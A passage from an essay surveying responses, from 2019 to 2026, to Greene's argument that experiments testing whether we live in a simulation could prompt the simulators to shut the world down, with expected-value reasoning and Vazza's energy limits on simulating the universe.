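Greene replied in the comments under Alexander's post. He said that he was a fan of the blog and that they seemed to agree on all the points raised: that experiments would probably detect nothing even if we are in a simulation, that philosophy about simulations doesn't carry the same risk as experiments, and that using too much computing power could get us shut down and is a serious concern. Alexander had called the danger from computing power the more serious one, but thought it could wait, because by the time it mattered we would have superintelligent machines to advise us.

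Greene then repeated that a test could benefit us only by producing the result that might also destroy us. He asked what we would gain besides knowledge, and said he would change his mind if there were a large benefit he hadn't thought of. He wrote that, given how simulation technology is currently used, the simulators seem more likely to terminate our simulation than to reward us.

Greene conceded that the op-ed had not clearly separated believing in the simulation hypothesis from observing something that would be impossible at the basement level. He said he had only 800 words and wanted to get people talking about the expected value of the experiments. He told readers that his paper argues that this value is negative, although in the paper he claims only that it may be. He treated the possibility of faked results as one more reason to expect a null result, but did not explain why simulators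 who could fake a result would instead respond to a discovery by ending the world.

On October 8 Greene discussed the subject with Wright for a little over an hour. According to the published timings, they spent about eight minutes on whether cosmic rays might reveal a simulation, and nearly fourteen on Greene's "dire warning" against trying to find out. They then discussed whether the simulation hypothesis is falsifiable. The last and longest part of the conversation was about whether the simulation is "just religion for atheists."

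### Keeping the proof secret, and crashing the universe

In 2020 *Philosophy Now* published *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation*, a light-hearted essay by Whitnall, a philosophy student in New Zealand. Whitnall asks what you should do if Elon Musk emails you proof that the universe is a simulation and tells you to keep it secret. Whitnall cites Greene's paper (with its title slightly wrong) rather than the op-ed, and advises you to keep the secret. Whitnall reasons that you should tell everyone if the simulators want to see how people react to the truth, but that they would then probably have made the evidence easier to find. The exception is if they are studying your decision, in which case you should take as long as possible to make it.

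This advice fits the paper surprisingly well, since Greene says there that a discovery spoils the simulation if it significantly affects the course of history, which a secret kept by one person wouldn't do. By the same reasoning, physicists could run a probe safely if they never told anyone what it found. But it is hard to believe they could keep such a secret, and keeping it would mean giving up most of the benefit of knowing.

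Whitnall also answers the fear that people would stop caring about one another if they learned they were simulated. You would know from your own case that a simulated person can be conscious, and others behave enough like you that they probably are too. The discovery would therefore give you no excuse to mistreat them.

Greene addressed his warning to physicists, but no named physicist seems to have replied to it directly in 2019 or 2020. The closest remark came from the cosmologist Max Tegmark at the 2016 debate in New York. Scientific American reported that he advised people to do "really interesting things" so that the simulators wouldn't shut them down. Tegmark was apparently joking, but the remark shows that at least one prominent physicist had thought of the danger.

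In *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, a 2020 column for Scientific American, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests, not very seriously, that the neatest test would be to crash the computer we are running on. This would be much riskier than looking at cosmic rays. We would build simulations whose inhabitants build simulations of their own, and so on, until the computer ran out of memory. We might get "a few microseconds of triumph" before everything stopped, or the simulators might restart us as if nothing had happened. The column credits Bostrom but does not mention Greene or the op-ed, and nothing in it shows that Scharf was responding to them.

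Greene's paper describes the same runaway demand for computing power, but he expects the simulators to terminate us to prevent it. Scharf's test is even closer to Russian roulette than the cosmic-ray search, because it would reveal the simulation by destroying it.

Scharf also considers how simulators might protect themselves without ending our world. They could make it mysteriously impossible for us to build simulated universes, or they could send us data from other simulations and let us think we were running our own. Greene doesn't consider the second method, which would limit the demand for computing power without changing the laws of physics or anyone's psychology. Scharf raises the same worry about both methods that Greene raises about repairs in general. Simulators who interfere may undermine what they hoped to learn about themselves, so they may have to let the simulation crash to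 get trustworthy results.

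## Replies from philosophers and physicists, 2022 to 2026

David Braddon-Mitchell of the University of Sydney and Andrew Latham of Aarhus University answered Greene in *Erkenntnis*, the journal that had published his paper. Their reply, *Ancestor Simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024. They thought Greene's argument needed an answer partly because it was spreading outside philosophy, and they cited the op-ed as evidence of this. They make a series of fallback arguments, each starting from the assumption that the previous one has failed, and conclude that if anyone develops a probe, we should use it.

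### Simulators who are simulated themselves

Greene assumes that the simulators want to know what could happen at the basement level because they live there. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham doubt that the simulators live there. They argue that the simulation hypothesis is plausible only if civilizations readily create simulations, and in that case simulated civilizations probably create them too. If there is only one layer of simulations, our simulators must be at the basement level. If there are more, and we are equally likely to be in any of them, the chance that our simulators are at the basement level is one in two with two layers and one in ten with ten.

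Simulators who suspected they were simulated themselves would want to know what happens to a civilization that finds out it is in a simulation. They could learn this by watching us, and might even end worlds whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to find out.

Counting every layer equally is a simplification. If each civilization runs a thousand simulations, the second layer contains a thousand times as many worlds as the first, so our simulators are even less likely to be at the basement level. But Greene expects simulators to prevent this nesting, because the computing power it requires grows without limit. If they never allow nesting, every simulated world has simulators at the basement level.

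Greene has another answer, which Edge quotes from the reply. Simulators who know they are simulated could still be doing research that our discovery would derail. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham say this is "no doubt true". A simulated historian, for example, can be as curious about the First World War as an unsimulated one. So their argument gives us reason to think that some simulators would welcome our discovery, but not that most would.

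### How much a discovery would change

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that even if the simulators do want to study ordinary history at the basement level, discovering that we live in a simulation would hardly disturb it. Greene says that the simulation hypothesis is a claim about what reality is made of and doesn't imply that our everyday beliefs are false. There would still be trees and clouds, and people would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. Simulators studying Australia's war against emus would get their results either way. Climate scientists would have no reason to change fields, and anyone trying to travel faster than light would still need the physics of our world. At most, some fundamental physicists might turn to studying the simulation.

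A referee suggested that learning that somebody made our world might weaken our sense that we make our own decisions. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that the simulators wouldn't interfere with anyone's decisions, since that would make the simulation useless. They add that perhaps most people already believe that a god or gods made the world, and that it is unclear how much this belief by itself changes their behavior. In early data from one of them, the idea that other agents control the world seemed to have a very small effect on people's sense of free will, though they don't put much weight on the data.

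Greene can most easily object on this point. Religions developed alongside the societies that hold them, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham admit that it is hard to separate the effects of believing in a creator from the history and culture that come with the belief. A laboratory proof would arrive suddenly, with good evidence, and would concern simulators who might switch us off. Governments might ban whole fields of physics for fear of the simulators. Other people might try to contact them or tamper with the program, possibilities that Beane and colleagues had already thought interesting to consider. Nobody knows how people would react, and we can't predict what governments would do from data on people's sense of free will.

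The argument also weakens the case for probes. If a discovery would change almost nothing, it may be worth little beyond the satisfaction of knowing, which would make *V*, its value in the formula above, small. A smaller chance of termination would then be enough to rule out a probe. The argument favors probes overall only if it reduces *t*, the chance of termination after a discovery, by more than it reduces *V*.

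### False discoveries and crashes

Even a discovery that greatly changed history might be useful to the simulators. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham distinguish probes that detect behavior that would not occur in an unsimulated world from probes that only appear to. In the cosmic-ray search, a real success would be finding a cubic pattern caused by the simulators' grid. In an unsimulated world, a faulty detector could show the same pattern, and people who believed it would react in the same way.

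They imagine two laboratories at the basement level, both named after Greene. Lab A wants to prove that its world is simulated. Lab B thinks such a proof is impossible but wants to know how society would react if Lab A published a convincing but mistaken one. So Lab B runs a simulation containing a copy of Lab A. If the copy announces a discovery, Lab B can watch the reaction and learn something about its own world, whether or not the announcement is correct.

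Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suggest that a probe's strange result can serve as a small departure from actual history for a simulator who wants to know what would follow from it. Any "what if" question about history requires such a departure. For example, to study a 1914 in which the Archduke survives, a simulator has to make the assassin miss.

Greene could reply that this helps only if the simulators are asking that question. Someone who reruns 1914 to study political systems loses data if the simulated people discover the simulation, even if that discovery would interest another researcher. A false discovery might also not last. Other physicists would repeat the measurement, fail to find the pattern and trace the fault, whereas a real grid would keep showing up in new detectors. The two histories might look alike for a few years and then diverge. Some mistakes could survive repetition,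 though. If space at the basement level consisted of discrete points, physicists there could keep finding a pattern and misreading it as proof of a simulation.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also consider whether a successful probe could end the world without anyone deciding to end it, by pushing the program into a state it can't handle, so that the universe turns to "gas or ooze" or stops. They answer that this would be bad programming, and that a badly written simulation could fail in all sorts of circumstances. The programmers may also have taken special care over an event as interesting as a probe. The two philosophers doubt that a probe's microscopic traces would alter history, since history would then have to depend on exactly when single particles decay, and if it does, ordinary experiments carry the same risk.

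This is convincing for a survey of cosmic rays, which doesn't require the program to do anything unusual. It is less convincing for tests designed to strain the program, such as Campbell's most elaborate experiment or Scharf's chain of nested simulations. Programmers often find faults by giving software unexpected inputs.

### When precaution points both ways

Even if each of these replies is probably right, probes may still be unsafe. If each of the three arguments about the simulators' interests independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three are wrong. Under Greene's formula, a one-in-a-million chance of termination is enough to rule out probes if *L*, the loss if our world ends, is a million times *V*.

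Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that precaution can't settle whether we should test for a simulation. The risk that the simulators would end a world that discovers it is simulated is a reason not to test, but they might instead end a world that fails to discover this, which would be a reason to test.

The formula can take account of this. Let *s* be the chance that the simulators end our world because we make no discovery. A discovery is worth (1 − *t*)*V* − *tL*, and no discovery is worth −*sL*. So a discovery is better than none by

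(1 − *t*)*V* + (*s* − *t*)*L*.

As before, multiplying the balance by *pq* gives the value of running the probe, which has the same sign. When *L* is much larger than *V*, that sign depends almost entirely on whether *t* is greater than *s*. If *t* and *s* are both 1% and *V* is 1, the balance is +0.99 for any *L*. If *L* is 1,000, raising only *t* to 2% makes the balance −9.02, and raising only *s* to 2% makes it +10.99.

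Greene therefore now has to show that simulators are more likely to end a simulation because of a discovery than for lack of one, not just that a discovery has some small chance of leading to termination. His evidence is that researchers abandon spoiled experiments and programmers terminate misbehaving programs. But researchers also stop drug trials when early results suggest that they will never show anything, which is the kind of behavior that *s* describes.

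Timing favors his argument, because physicists who decline to run a probe this year can still run it later, but termination can't be reversed. Simulators hoping for a discovery also have little reason to give up on people who only recently thought of looking. So *s* is probably very small for one postponed experiment, and larger for the permanent abstention that the op-ed hoped for.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether we can estimate such chances at all. In a 2026 blog post that doesn't mention Greene, he asks why we should be entitled to any views about the simulators' aims. He even allows for the possibility that nobody built the computer and random fluctuations of matter produced it. Schwarz is fairly confident that we aren't simulated, because he thinks we have as little reason to believe in a hidden outer layer of reality as to believe that everything will turn into plum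 jam tomorrow. That lowers *p* but doesn't change the sign of the formula. His doubt about the simulators' aims is a stronger objection to Greene's argument, because it leaves us no reason to think that *t* is larger than *s*.

### Bostrom's answer on physics experiments

In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom agrees with Greene, writing that if some experiment could give us clear evidence one way or the other, "we should probably not do it". He gives the same reason as Greene and agrees that philosophical arguments carry no such danger.

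But he doubts that anyone could design the experiment, because the simulators could fake its result. He compares trying to "hack the simulation" to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be even more foolish if it could.

Bostrom's confidence in the simulators' abilities creates the same difficulty for Greene's warning as Alexander's argument on Slate Star Codex. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom says that simulators could edit the memories of people who had noticed something suspicious, or go back to a saved copy and run the simulation again. Either would be a much smaller repair than the new laws of physics Greene had in mind. Going back to a saved copy would erase everything since the save, but that is better than losing the world. Bostrom also points out that simulators could end a civilization for using too much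 computing power without ending the people in it. If the simulators could move those people elsewhere, *L* would be smaller than Greene supposes.

The FAQ also describes a way to learn about the simulation hypothesis without a probe. If our civilization approached technological maturity with no disaster in sight, Bostrom's first possibility, early extinction, would become less likely and the other two more likely. People at the basement level could make the same observation, so by Greene's reasoning it shouldn't endanger a simulation.

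### Other kinds of simulation

Greene and Bostrom both have ancestor simulations in mind. Eliott Edge, a writer on simulation theory, argued in a 2024 essay that fear of a shutdown makes sense only under some versions of the simulation hypothesis. Edge lists many proposed reasons for a shutdown, including that the simulators might have the answer they wanted, be appalled by the suffering, or turn us off by accident. He regards these as guesses that assume posthumans made our universe for study or amusement, and notes that one could ask the same things about God.

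Campbell's experiments are based on Edge's alternative. If conscious observers are players from outside the simulation, they could survive its end, and nobody need be comparing our history with an unsimulated one. That would remove Greene's main reason to expect termination, but not every reason, since Campbell and colleagues suppose that the system tries to avoid detection.

The essay also describes an experiment that the physicist Melvin Vopson proposed in 2022. Vopson thinks information has a small mass, and wants to look for signs of that mass when matter and antimatter annihilate each other. A positive result would be a much weaker reason for alarm than a cubic pattern in cosmic rays, because information could have mass in a universe that isn't a simulation.

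In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, the philosopher Saad (2023) estimates how likely people are to run large social simulations, meaning those with at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, which needn't be conscious. He puts the chance that people will run thousands of them within a century above 90%, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation stops technological progress. He sees about a 60% chance that simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he puts the chance that people will run them on a large scale at 75%, and the chance that a universal ban will prevent this at about 5%. Greene's advice not to build ancestor simulations may therefore be hard to enforce, although most of the simulations Saad describes would not recreate the past.

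Saad also gives a reason to build simulations. Researchers could simulate many variations of the twenty-first century and count how often nuclear war breaks out, or test a dangerous technology in a simulation before inventing it in reality. Greene thinks the benefits of running ancestor simulations can't match the loss of our world. But the benefit could be a lower chance of losing our world in some other way, and running the simulations would make sense if they reduced the risk of extinction by more than they increased the risk of termination. Many of them might not need conscious inhabitants, let alone inhabitants who build their own simulations and use up the simulators' computing power.

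### Whether anyone could run our world

Greene's warning would be unnecessary if nobody could simulate our world. Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, argued in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (*Frontiers in Physics*, 2025) that nobody in a universe like ours could do so.

He starts from the principle that computing uses energy. Physics sets a limit on how much information a region can contain. For a region of radius *R* with total energy *E*, including the energy of its mass, the limit in bits is

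2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2),

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Vazza multiplies the two to get the minimum energy needed to write down a complete description of the region. He generously assumes that the computer runs at the temperature of the microwave background, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

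He applies this to three cases. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.)

| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to store it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs | About 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ ergs | Roughly the mass of a globular star cluster, turned into energy |
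| The Earth in low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ ergs | The Sun's output over two minutes |

The smallest detail in the first two cases is the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of space are expected to fail. In the third case, Vazza bases the limit on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. He argues that a coarser simulation could not reproduce the high-energy neutrinos that the IceCube observatory at the South Pole has detected.

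An advanced civilization might find the energy to store the third simulation, but running it is harder. To track the neutrinos, the computer has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would need more than a million years to simulate one second. The inhabitants wouldn't notice the delay, as Aaronson said of the 2017 disproof, but energy would still be a problem. If the computer rewrites every bit at every step, one simulated second uses about 10⁶⁷ ergs, several times the energy equivalent of the Milky Way's entire mass.

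Vazza concludes that this rules out a "Matrix" scenario, in which our descendants or their machines simulate us from a universe with our physics. He doesn't rule out every other scenario, because some of the million imaginary universes he generated with different physical constants could run the low-detail simulation of Earth. He considers universes with entirely different laws impossible to test for, just as Pac-Man could never work out from inside the game that our world has gravity.

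Critics replied that Vazza had refuted something nobody had proposed. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his paper in the same journal and explained their objection in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. Bostrom had written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible. He argued that a simulation needed only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong, and that the simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. On this view, the program only has to give IceCube a plausible signal, without tracking a neutrino through the planet. Bostrom makes the same objection in the FAQ. A 2026 preprint that draws on biology to answer Vazza proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them.

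Vazza had anticipated this in a paragraph. He granted that physics can't exclude a simulation of one person's brain, but argued that simulating many people in a consistent world would soon require a detailed model of the planet, especially once they began doing experiments. Simulism replies that he asserts this without showing it, which is fair, since he gives no calculation for a world that fills in details on demand, but Simulism doesn't give one either. It cites an estimate that people process only about ten bits per second in their behavior, which doesn't tell us how much computation it would take to simulate a brain. Simulism also quotes a passage from Bostrom that gives Vazza some support, because it makes an exception for machines that depend on unobserved microscopic processes to produce results we can check.

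In April 2026 Vazza replied on the social network Mastodon, joking that he had been wrong and we might live in a simulation. He stood by the paper and attributed the dispute to "a clash of scholar cultures". He said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test and had been open about the ones it can't.

If Vazza is right about universes like ours, believers in the simulation hypothesis can still place the simulators in a universe with different physics. But Greene's argument is about simulators who study their own past. The less their universe resembles ours, the less reason they have to treat our history as a version of theirs, and the less reason Greene has to think that a discovery would spoil their research.

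If Edge and Brown are right, that problem goes away, because simulators with our physics could run a simulation that fills in the world only where somebody looks. But such a world probably has no underlying grid for cosmic rays to reveal. Its program would have to generate the detectors' readings, and could just as easily generate readings that show no sign of a simulation.
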